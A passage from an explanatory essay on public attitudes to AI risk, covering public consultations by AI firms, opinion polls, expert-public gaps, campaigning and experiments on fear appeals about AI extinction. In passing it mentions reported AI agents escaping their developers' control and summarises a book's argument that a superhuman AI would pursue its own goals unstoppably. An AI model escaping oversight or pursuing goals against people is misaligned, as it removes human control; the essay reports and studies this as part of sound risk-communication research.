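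These processes were slow, but the American attempt to site a repository without consent has taken just as long and produced none. Consent may not fully explain the difference. Finland and Sweden found willing hosts beside working reactors, where many residents knew the industry and depended on it for jobs, and money helped. These were also the communities left after others had refused or dropped out. Only the host communities had a vote, so people along the transport routes had no say in the decision. Still, when residents can refuse, the company has to answer their questions, and they have less need to exaggerate the danger to be heard.

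### When dialogue is a repair job

By 2006 Wynne thought officials had recreated the deficit model in a new form, using dialogue to make up for a lack of public trust rather than knowledge, which they had once tried to supply with leaflets. Rowe and colleagues describe the same shift.

Wynne objected in *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science* that engagement meant to restore trust leaves the institution's own conduct out of the discussion. If people distrust a ministry because it hides uncertainty or defines every issue as a question of safety, inviting them to a meeting about safety repeats the behaviour they object to. He also thought that trying to produce trust was self-defeating. An institution can make itself more trustworthy but can't decide whether others will trust it, and people who notice that a dialogue exists to win their trust have a reason to withhold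 it.

GM Nation? partly fits this description. Its organisers did let the public choose many of the questions, and respondents agreed on 93% of the feedback forms that profit drove GM technology more than the public interest did. But the government based its decision on each crop's effects on wildlife, the part of the argument its scientists had measured. Wynne's criticism gives officials no guidance for cases where the public distrusts an institution that has behaved well, as health officials largely had over the MMR vaccine. Repairing trust is a sensible aim in such cases, though letting outsiders examine the evidence would probably help more than holding a meeting.

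### Consulting the public about AI

AI companies have run some of the public consultations about AI. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans which rules a chatbot should follow. Participants voted online on one another's suggestions and could add their own. The researchers turned the popular suggestions into a list of principles, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own, and trained an experimental model on it. The model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's list and showed less social bias in tests. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the list it used for its commercial model, Claude.

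That was a real but small change to a product. The participants heard no evidence and did not deliberate, so the exercise was closer to a survey than a mini-public. In 2025, OpenAI similarly asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to compare answers from its models. It changed some parts of its published rules for the models that people disagreed with, but rejected some other changes that their answers suggested.

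Meta's 2023 forum came closer to deliberation. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran it as a deliberative poll with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants discussed questions such as whether chatbots should act like humans, and came away with a somewhat better opinion of AI. Opinion in the narrow-but-deep groups moved the opposite way, but those groups discussed a different topic. People who spend a weekend discussing how chatbots should behave have less reason to become alarmed than people who spend two weeks reading about the unknown effects of a new food.

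Belgium put a broader question to the public during its 2024 presidency of the Council of the European Union. It convened 60 people chosen by lot to say how the EU should develop and use AI. They met over three weekends, starting in February. EU negotiators had settled the main terms of the AI Act, the EU's AI law, in December 2023, so the panel met too late to influence the law and could only advise on what came next.

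None of the three company exercises was about catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI will cause mass death or lasting harm on a global scale. People could tell Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta how politely a chatbot should refuse a request, but none of the companies asked whether to build a more powerful system, or what evidence of safety the public would want to see first. The companies also decided which answers to use, whereas Eurajoki's councillors could have turned the waste company down.

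## What people fear and resent about AI, and how they have been answered

Pollsters have asked the public whether companies should build more powerful AI systems, though Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Earlier that month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow development than stop it. People who want AI to slow down may be afraid of it, angry with its makers, or just cautious, and an answer that suits one of these groups may be useless to the others.

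### What the polls ask

In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. More than half (52%) were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. Another 37% felt both equally, and 9% were more excited than concerned. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the rise in concern came between 2021 and 2023. Among adults under 30, concern is still rising, and in 2026 it reached a majority (55%) for the first time.

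*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys of randomly recruited participants, and in all five, more people were negative about AI than positive. The size of the gap depended heavily on which answers people could choose from. Pew offered a middle answer, which many people chose, and the worried outnumbered the enthusiasts by almost six to one. Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, with no middle answer, and 55% chose harm while 34% chose good, a ratio of less than two to one. An AI company could therefore truthfully say that a third of Americans expect AI to do more good than harm, while its critics could cite the fewer than a tenth who are mainly excited about it.

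Roser also notes that Pew's 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition, so some of the rise since then may come from the wording. He left out polls whose participants sign up themselves, because these can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew found 3% when it asked a random sample.

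People can sign up for YouGov's panel themselves, so its results need more caution. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Pew asked a different question and found a much smaller gap, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited. Republicans may be nearly as uneasy as Democrats but less willing to call the risks very serious, or the polls' results may differ because of their samples.

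Americans also have unusually little confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI. In a 2023 study of 17 countries, cited in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 86% of people in China were confident that their government could do so, compared with 49% in the United States and 45% in Britain. People in China may be less free to say otherwise. A more recent Stanford comparison of 30 countries ranked Americans last for faith in their leaders' ability to regulate AI, according to a New York Times column reprinted in The Irish Times.

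*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) reanalysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people that the German government commissioned in June 2023. Germans' support for legal rules on AI depended strongly on their politics and on whether they thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. A German who opposes further rules may therefore simply think the planned ones are adequate.

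### Fear of what is coming

In the Pew survey, 71% thought AI would leave the United States with fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024, and 5% thought it would create more. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), an Associated Press report on an October poll in which 64% held that view, quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver. He can picture self-driving trucks driving the motorway day and night. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which machines try to wipe out humanity, and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His worry closely fits the psychologists' description of fear, since he is unsure what will happen and thinks it is beyond his control.

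So far the evidence on jobs is mixed. Tech Trenches' *Everyone Hates AI. Half of Them Use It*, a blog post by a manager of software teams, cites layoff announcements counted by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. By the end of October 2026, American employers had given AI as the reason for 121,401 job cuts that year, about one in five. But they announced 44% fewer cuts overall than in the same months of 2025, and an employer may blame AI because it sounds better than weak sales. None of this refutes the prediction that AI will cause job losses over twenty years.

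Many people also fear losing control of AI, though it is hard to say how strongly. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone can be somewhat concerned about a 1% chance of extinction, so the answers don't show how likely people think extinction is. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. The poll followed a summer of warnings about agents that had escaped their developers' control, yet 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March.

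A frightened person and an angry one could both describe themselves as "concerned", but Chapman University's annual Survey of American Fears asks people directly how afraid they are. In April 2026 it included questions about AI for the first time, and 51.9% of 1,221 adults said they were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm politics. According to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report on the results, only corrupt officials and another world war frightened more people. Harm to the economy came seventh, at 49.7%. Among people who used AI every week, 46% were afraid for politics, compared with 55% of those who never used it. This may be because using AI calms people or because frightened people avoid it.

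### Anger at who decides

The surveys are less informative about anger. Most come no closer to it than questions about trust and fairness. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none at all. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a survey from December 2025, found that 44% of voters expected AI to increase income inequality and 20% expected it to reduce it. In a poll of Californians by the campaign group TechEquity, cited in Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited*, 59% thought AI would mostly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations. People can hold any of these opinions without being angry, but anger usually involves judgements like these.

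Some people are both afraid and angry. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who uses AI to prepare her lessons, told the Associated Press that she worries about what it will do to children. She was also frustrated with President Trump because she thought he was letting the companies "do whatever they want". A safer chatbot for teenagers might reduce her fear, but it would not answer her complaint about who makes the rules.

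It is unclear who people like her would want to make them. In the Fox survey, the technology industry was the top choice to oversee AI, at 28%, just ahead of state governments and Congress. Trust in AI companies is low, but people who distrust them may distrust politicians as much. In the Associated Press poll, about four in ten Americans said they trusted neither party on AI.

Data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, have given the anger a local target. TAG24's *AI anxiety goes on full display with voter unease*, an AFP report from May 2026, cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans said they would oppose a data centre in their area, while 53% would oppose a nuclear power plant. Data centres met more opposition even though they can't melt down and Slovic's League members and students ranked nuclear power first for risk. According to Christabel Randolph, who runs a Washington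 think tank on digital policy, people are angry about the noise, the pollution, and the effect on electricity bills and water. Someone could object to all of these and still think chatbots are harmless.

Other complaints concern uses of AI that people never agreed to. The column in The Irish Times describes a pilot scheme in Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, that used AI to decide which treatments to approve. Some patients waited weeks longer for their procedures. The columnist contrasts the United States with the Nordic countries, where workers often have a formal say in how their employers use AI and can bargain over it. Those countries also have stronger welfare states, so workers' influence may not be the reason people there are more relaxed about AI.

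### The same questions for experts and the public

In most earlier disputes over technology, the experts were calmer than the public. With AI, some of the best-known experts are among the most alarmed, but surveys find that experts as a group are more optimistic than the public. In 2025 Pew compared the two groups' views on AI's long-term effects, using surveys from 2024. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) put similar questions to the public and to people who develop AI and language technology. Stanford's 2026 AI Index compared views on work.

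| Percentage who think | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's long-term effects will be good (Pew, 2025) | 56 | 17 |
| AI's long-term effects will be good (*Do as I Say, Not as You Do*) | 33 | 10 |
| AI will improve how people do their jobs (AI Index) | 73 | 23 |

The experts in the second row are much gloomier than those in the first, so the size of the gap depends partly on who counts as an expert. The third row comes from the Tech Trenches post, which says the two groups also differ in who owns shares in AI companies and who loses a job. AI engineers have no special knowledge of labour markets, so the relevant experts on employment would be economists.

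*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared the views of experts and the public in more detail. It used 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from creating many jobs to regarding humans as a threat. Each participant rated 15 of them for how likely, risky, useful and welcome they were. The 119 academic experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more useful than the 1,110 members of the public did. The public expected less from AI but disliked it more, so higher expectations don't explain its greater worry.

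The two groups also weighed risk differently. Risk counted half as much as benefit in the public's overall verdicts, but only a third as much in the experts'. Information about the size of a risk can't resolve a disagreement about how much risk should count.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a study in which American voters thought risks to society as a whole were more likely and more serious than AI experts did, although both groups favoured regulation. It also cites a large survey in which AI researchers gave extremely bad outcomes a chance too high to ignore. Most experts therefore agree with worried voters that a catastrophe could happen, but think it is less likely.

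The public's fear that AI will cause human extinction is weak evidence that the danger is real, because much of that fear may come from experts' public statements. Brauner and colleagues cite earlier research arguing that such statements, rather than any actual disaster, can make people see AI as an existential threat.

*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 330 Americans with those of the 100 people on a *Time* magazine list of influential figures in AI. The public feared losing control of AI, while the influential figures talked more about regulating it. The researchers suspect that talk of regulation distracts attention from profit. Their evidence doesn't show this, because they took the influential figures' views from magazine interviews about their careers and never asked them the questions put to the public.

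### Doomers, graduates and campaign money

Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, told a podcast in January 2026 that the backlash had been "extremely hurtful". According to Futurism, he blamed it on a negative story spread by "doomers", a mocking name for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. In August Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published a 6,500-word essay about the good AI would do. In *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI*, Wilkins (2026) quotes Zuckerberg as surprised that what many AI developers say is "so filled with doom", and reads the remark as a jab at Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

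Huang may be partly right about the fear of extinction, since few people would have thought of it without hearing a warning. But job losses were already one of the main reasons for Americans' concern in Pew's 2021 survey, before ChatGPT and the best-known open letters about AI. Executives have also predicted such losses. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has often said that AI could wipe out whole professions. And families can see that their electricity bills have gone up without hearing warnings about AI.

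Some executives seem to be answering the complaint that AI doesn't work very well. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote in late 2025 that it "cracks me up" to hear people call AI underwhelming. That doesn't address the fear of a truck driver who thinks AI will work well enough to replace him.

In a graduation speech at the University of Arizona in May 2026, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, urged students not to be afraid of AI, which he said would touch every profession, classroom and hospital. They booed him loudly. A week earlier, graduates in Florida had booed a property executive who called AI "the next industrial revolution". At Middle Tennessee State University, the head of a record company told students to embrace the change, adding, "You can hear me now, or you can pay me later," and they booed him too.

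These speeches presented AI as something that would happen to the audience. In Sandman's terms, they stressed two of the most upsetting qualities a risk can have, being coerced and being controlled by others. Schmidt had shown a better understanding of the problem a year before, when he and a co-author argued in an essay that many Americans found AI a nuisance in their daily lives and that more people outside Silicon Valley needed to feel its benefits. The boos are poor evidence of what students in general think, though, because a video of a hostile crowd spreads much further than one of a polite crowd.

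AI companies have also spent heavily on advertising and political influence. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that backs candidates who want AI regulated. The New York Times columnist argues that the industry's spending is a large part of why people dislike it. She offers no evidence for that, but campaign money seems unlikely to reassure people who believe that a few rich companies are making everyone's decisions.

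### Giving ground

Other answers have been concessions. Microsoft dropped a planned data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after residents objected. In January 2026 it promised to pay enough for electricity that its data centres would not raise other people's bills, and said it would not ask towns for property tax cuts. These concessions addressed residents' complaints without requiring anyone to change their mind about AI.

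The Trump administration also shifted, at least for a while. It had removed safety requirements introduced under President Biden and treated regulation as an obstacle to competing with China. By May 2026, according to the AFP report, it wanted to vet AI models before their release, was urging Congress to adopt national rules, and had discussed safeguards with China. Trump said of AI that "we have to be careful with it". AFP presented this as a retreat in response to public anger, and local officials who supported AI projects had been losing elections. The administration may also have been reacting to what the newest models could do.

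By October Trump was resisting calls to slow AI down, including from the heads of some AI companies. In the Associated Press poll, 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of the issue. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Officials who want to go faster can't easily claim public support.

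### From the experts to everyone else

People who want the public to worry more about AI have changed their audience over the past few years. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a pause if the laboratories refused. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included leading researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Both documents were public, but they worked by showing officials and other experts who had signed.

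The change is clearest at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which had worked for two decades mainly on the technical problem of making advanced AI safe. In January 2024 it announced that it no longer expected this research to succeed in time and would put policy and communication first. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, then wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for general readers. They argue that companies train AI systems rather than design them line by line, so nobody can choose exactly which goals a system ends up with. They also argue that a system far more capable than people would pursue those goals at our expense, and that we could not stop it. They want an international treaty to halt the development of such systems.

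In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, this time calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and there was "strong public buy-in". The 2023 letters had not made public buy-in a condition. Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, both signed the statement. Neither is an expert in machine learning, but they can reach people that a computer scientist can't.

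Many campaigners assume that people would demand a halt if they understood how much danger they were in. This resembles the deficit model, except that the public supposedly lacks fear instead of knowledge. Polls suggest that much of the fear was already there. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a new think tank that favours caution, commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,001 voters. Axios reported that 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up, and that about three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten human existence. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* quoted a newsletter in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, remarked that elite and popular opinion seemed to diverge. Three years later, Quinnipiac found 73% concerned about human survival. The polls used different questions and samples, so they can't show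 a trend, but nothing in them suggests that the public was calm in 2023.

A campaigner could reply that agreeing with a pollster takes no effort. The householders in New Jersey who wouldn't spend $20 on a radon test might also have said they were concerned about radon. Brauner and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which most people worried more about concrete problems such as job losses than about extinction. So there may be a deficit in how much the danger matters to people when they vote. But Theusch, the truck driver, had already thought of killer robots and lacked any way to do something about them.

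Some campaigners now work with the worries people already have. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards on advanced systems, also counts job losses linked to AI, and the New York Times column used its total of almost 120,000. In 2026 Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on the left, and James Fishback, a candidate for governor of Florida, on the right, called for a moratorium on data centres. Sandman thought that anger about second-hand smoke had saved smokers' lives. Anger about electricity bills might similarly slow the development of dangerous AI, but it might equally drive the data centres to another country, or end as soon as the bills came down.

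### Threats and attacks

Most opposition to AI has been peaceful. The protest group PauseAI, which began in 2023, commits its members to non-violence. In September 2025, protesters went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London. That November, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after an alleged threat from someone formerly associated with another group, Stop AI.

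In April 2026 a young man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in California. A few days earlier, someone had fired shots at the front door of an Indiana city councillor who had spoken in favour of a data centre, and left a note under his doormat that read "No Data Centers". AFP's report on the attack on Altman's home gave no motive, but the New York Times columnist counted it as anti-AI violence.

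The attacker's reasons affect how people can respond. If he was angry about lost jobs or rising bills, the attack resembles the one in Indiana, and companies and governments can do something about the grievance. If he believed OpenAI was about to cause human extinction, campaigners who give that warning in public have a harder problem, because someone who accepts it may conclude that almost anything is justified to prevent extinction. Two attacks are far too few to show that warnings make violence more likely, and in the one attack where the grievance is known, it was about a building.

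## What warnings about catastrophic AI risk do to those who hear them

People who warn the public that AI could cause human extinction usually hope that fear will lead to action. Psychologists call such a message a fear appeal, because it tries to change what people believe or do by frightening them. They have tested fear appeals for more than sixty years, mostly about dangers such as smoking, unsafe driving and disease. Since 2023 a few researchers and campaigners have also tested warnings about AI. Their results seem to conflict, but some of them measured how worried people became, while others asked which warnings people found most compelling.

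### Controlling the danger or the fear

The communication researcher Kim Witte introduced the extended parallel process model, an influential theory of fear appeals, in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). She applied it to risks from technology and the environment in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995). According to the model, someone who hears a warning first judges how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems small, they lose interest, like the householders who wouldn't test for radon.

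If the threat seems serious, people go on to consider efficacy, which means whether a protective action works and whether they can take it. A woman who learns she is at risk of skin cancer, and who trusts sunscreen, will probably start using it. Witte calls this danger control. A woman who thinks it is too late for sunscreen to help her is just as frightened, but all she can do is manage the fear. She may refuse to think about cancer, or decide the message is meant to manipulate her. Witte calls this fear control, and people doing it tend not to take precautions.

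The model implies that a warning can be too frightening. Someone who is moderately confident in sunscreen will take more care as the threat seems to grow, until the threat outweighs her confidence and she gives up. Witte calls this the critical point, and it is hard to predict because threat and confidence have no common unit. This also makes the model hard to refute. Whenever a frightening message fails, someone can say the audience had passed the critical point, unless researchers measured people's confidence beforehand.

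Witte thought that the hazards people rate as both dreaded and unknown in Slovic's surveys, such as radioactive waste, combine high threat with low efficacy. Advanced AI seems to be one of these hazards. Witte cited a French poll taken near two nuclear power stations after the Chernobyl accident, when European governments were telling people that their own reactors were safe. Only 11% wanted to know about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened.

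The model also fits AI less well in how it treats protest. Witte suggested that neighbours of a reactor who hold angry protests are controlling their fear, like neighbours who ignore the reactor. But protests can reduce the danger by leading to tighter rules or even closing the reactor. Witte's view makes sense for skin cancer, where anger at a leaflet protects nobody. Most of the proposed protections against catastrophic AI risk are collective, such as laws and treaties, so a protest that Witte would count as a sign that a warning failed may be what the campaigner wanted.

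### Smokers, drivers and tree planters

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment showed one group a frightening message and another a milder one or none, then compared their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. On average, the frightening messages moved people 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction. A typical person who saw one ended up further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group.

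The evidence supported Witte's model only in part. Messages that included statements about efficacy worked better than those that didn't, as she would expect. In one pair of samples, a threat raised smokers' intention to quit by 0.81 standard deviations when the message stressed efficacy, and had no effect when it didn't. But messages without efficacy statements did not backfire on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no other circumstances in which fear appeals did. Very frightening messages were no worse than moderately frightening ones, although only 21 samples allowed that comparison.

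Some experiments did backfire badly. In one from the 1960s, 52 smokers moved about one and a half standard deviations in the wrong direction. With so many small samples, a few results like this could easily happen by chance. Reviewers have also disagreed about the average effect. Tannenbaum's team cite one earlier review that found no effect on some outcomes and another that found negative effects.

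These results may not carry over to AI. The participants were 23 years old on average, and most answered within a day of seeing the message. The messages mostly concerned things people could do for themselves, such as wearing a helmet or getting a tetanus vaccination. Dolores Albarracín, who worked on the review, advised against relying on fear alone even for these, according to Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015). She thought teaching people the skills they need to change would usually work better.

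It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from fear, because only 71 of the 248 studies measured fear. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a review of road-safety research, discusses a theory that emotions change behaviour mostly by teaching people lessons afterwards. For example, a driver who frightens himself by overtaking near a bend resolves not to do it again. If the theory is right, reading about a danger may teach people less than a narrow escape would. People could not learn this way from human extinction, because nobody would survive it, but they might learn from a smaller accident with AI.

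Climate change is a closer comparison, since no one can prevent it alone. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published an experiment with almost 60,000 people in 63 countries, which compared eleven short ways of encouraging people to act on climate change. One of them, a gloomy message designed to arouse negative emotions, increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any other method. Participants could also get real trees planted by working through pages of tedious number-checking. None of the eleven methods made people do more of this work, and several made them do less. Someone who measured only sharing would therefore have overestimated how much the gloomy message moved people to act.

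### Making people worry

Warnings about AI make people more worried, at least for a few minutes. The best evidence on how they do this comes from an experiment with 1,200 Americans that Johanna Roniger ran for her master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned them to read one of three articles or none. All three articles said that AI might become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe if someone misused it or people lost control of it. One article described only the risks, one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and one began with fear and ended with hope.

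The fearful article raised people's ratings of the risk most and the hopeful one least. On a scale from 1 to 7, 2% of those who read no article gave existential risk from AI the top rating, compared with 9% of those who read the fearful article. The share giving the lowest rating fell by two-thirds. But readers found the fearful article less credible than the others, which cancelled out part of its effect.

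In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, tested real news items on 500 Americans and Dutch people and published the results in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*. Before and after reading an article or watching a video about the risk, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. There was no comparison group, so some of the rise may come from participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Participants also listed possible causes of extinction, and on average 40% ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. This partly tests memory, since anyone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction is likely to think of AI when asked again.

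Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares gave the talk, which was about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising some counterarguments. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards.

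The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience gave the same answer both times. The median moved more because people had to choose from seven ranges. One range ran from 40% to 60% and the next from 60% to 80%, so the median had to either stay the same or jump by 20 points.

People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more:

| Knew about the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change (points) |
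|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The last row covers only ten people, two of whom lowered their estimates, and all the participants rated their own expertise. But the pattern makes sense, because someone who already knows an argument has less to learn from hearing it again. It also suggests that campaigners' warnings will have less effect as more people hear the argument.

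The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% of them already agreed beforehand that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 180 people came, but only 89 answered both surveys. Another 40 answered only the first, and any who were unmoved by the talk may have been less inclined to fill in the second. The question also asked people to assume that AI companies would meet little outside interference, so someone who expected governments to step in could expect extinction under that assumption and still think it unlikely in reality.

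Kestin and Soares also found that people, especially those who had known little about the subject, became more confident in their estimates. They took this as a sign that people had genuinely updated their beliefs. That may be so, but an hour with a persuasive speaker can make people more confident whether or not the speaker is right.

### One victim or many

An AI catastrophe is hard to describe vividly because it hasn't happened and would affect everyone. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study of how much vividness matters, led by Tabi Ward, an honours student. She and her colleagues asked 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia to read a short story about an AI risk, such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that gave statistics about the scale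 of the problem.

Both the statistical versions and the stories about individual victims raised concern. The stories raised it more, but only by 0.06, which is small whether the unit is a point on the scale or a standard deviation. According to the text, this was because readers found the individual stories more vivid, but according to a caption under the graph, they found them less vivid. The caption is probably wrong, because in the published results the statistical versions aroused less concern and vividness accounted for most of the gap.

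Most of the stories were about harms that have already happened. The exception was an imagined future attack with a nerve agent designed by AI, and the version with a single victim was the most compelling story of all. So a story about a possible catastrophe can hold people's attention, but a nerve agent is much easier to picture than the loss of control over a superintelligent system.

Sunstein warned that vividness can also mislead. One reader objected in a comment on *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* that raising concern is a good aim only if people also understand something true. Ward and her colleagues did not claim that more concern was good in itself, and they suggested that the television series *Chernobyl* may have gone too far.

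### Does extinction crowd out everything else?

Critics often say that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. The university summarised the experiments in *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025). Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, some saw ones about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read about AI's benefits.

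The catastrophic headlines increased people's fear of a catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms, which remained greater. People apparently don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide among dangers. This large randomised experiment is stronger evidence than a survey of an audience before and after a talk, but it tested only a few headlines read in one sitting. Newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, so warnings about extinction could still crowd out other problems in politics even if they don't make readers less concerned about those problems.

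### Regulation or a pause

Campaigners mostly want people to worry about AI so that they will support some policy. Roniger asked participants whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the United States regulates new drugs. All three articles increased support compared with reading nothing. The hopeful article increased it most, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance.

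People who read the hopeful article thought regulation would be more effective, and this seems to explain part of the increase. That fits Witte's model, since the article gave them a reason to think something would work. One person's letter to a politician has almost no chance of changing the law, so a warning about AI can rarely make its readers feel personally effective. But it may be enough for them to believe the law itself would help. People who felt more afraid also supported regulation more.

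But the fearful article did the most to increase support for a six-month pause in developing some kinds of AI, and people who felt more hopeful supported the pause less. Someone who has just read that safety work is making good progress may well see less need to stop. So campaigners can sound hopeful if they want a regulator, but may lose support by doing so if they want a halt.

Roniger urged caution about her results because she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She used only one article of each type, so the differences may come from some other feature of the writing. She could assign people an article but not an emotion, so her finding about fear and support for regulation is a correlation. People who already wanted regulation may have been more likely to feel afraid.

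### Coming last in a forced ranking

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans considered messages about existential risk the least compelling of six themes. In October 2025, the study tested 18 short messages, three on each theme, on 1,063 people. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. People aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk fourth.

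Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. Their method can't show this, because a forced ranking always puts something last, even if it works. Suppose 5% of people would sign a petition without seeing any message, 9% would sign after a message about extinction and 10% after one about jobs. The extinction message would nearly double the number of signatures but could still come last. A message could also come first without persuading anybody. The test had no group of people who didn't see a given message, so it couldn't measure that message's effect.

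The ranking is still useful to a campaigner who has room for only one message. But with three messages per theme, one badly worded message can make a whole theme look weak. A message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real pulled down the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been neutral.

The researchers say that they are also campaigners. They open the paper by arguing that the public needs to be mobilised on AI, and two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which aims to do this. But they share the worry about extinction, so they had no obvious motive to make warnings about it look weak.

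They explain the result mainly by people's tendency to avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They admit that they have not tested any of these explanations on AI. The explanation about death looks doubtful. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several predictions from the theory that people defend themselves against reminders of death, and found no support for them in 89 samples whose messages mentioned death. Weapons of mass destruction also ranked above existential risk, although messages about either bring mass death to mind.

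The third explanation is more plausible, and would also explain why warnings about jobs and children succeed. It may not always apply, though. One of the paper's own examples of a successful warning is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, which its audience had never lived through. The researchers reply that many people at the time still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This suggests that people can respond to an unprecedented disaster if they have seen something similar enough.

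The ranking does not contradict Roniger's results or the Zurich experiments, because people who hear a warning about extinction can become more worried about it and still worry about it less than they worry about their jobs.

### From worry to action

None of these studies of AI warnings recorded whether anyone signed a petition, joined a group or changed their vote. At most, they measured what people said they intended to do. In Roniger's experiment, the fearful and hopeful articles both made people slightly more likely to say they would read more about the risks or talk to someone about them. Judging by the climate experiment, talking is one of the easier things to get frightened people to do.

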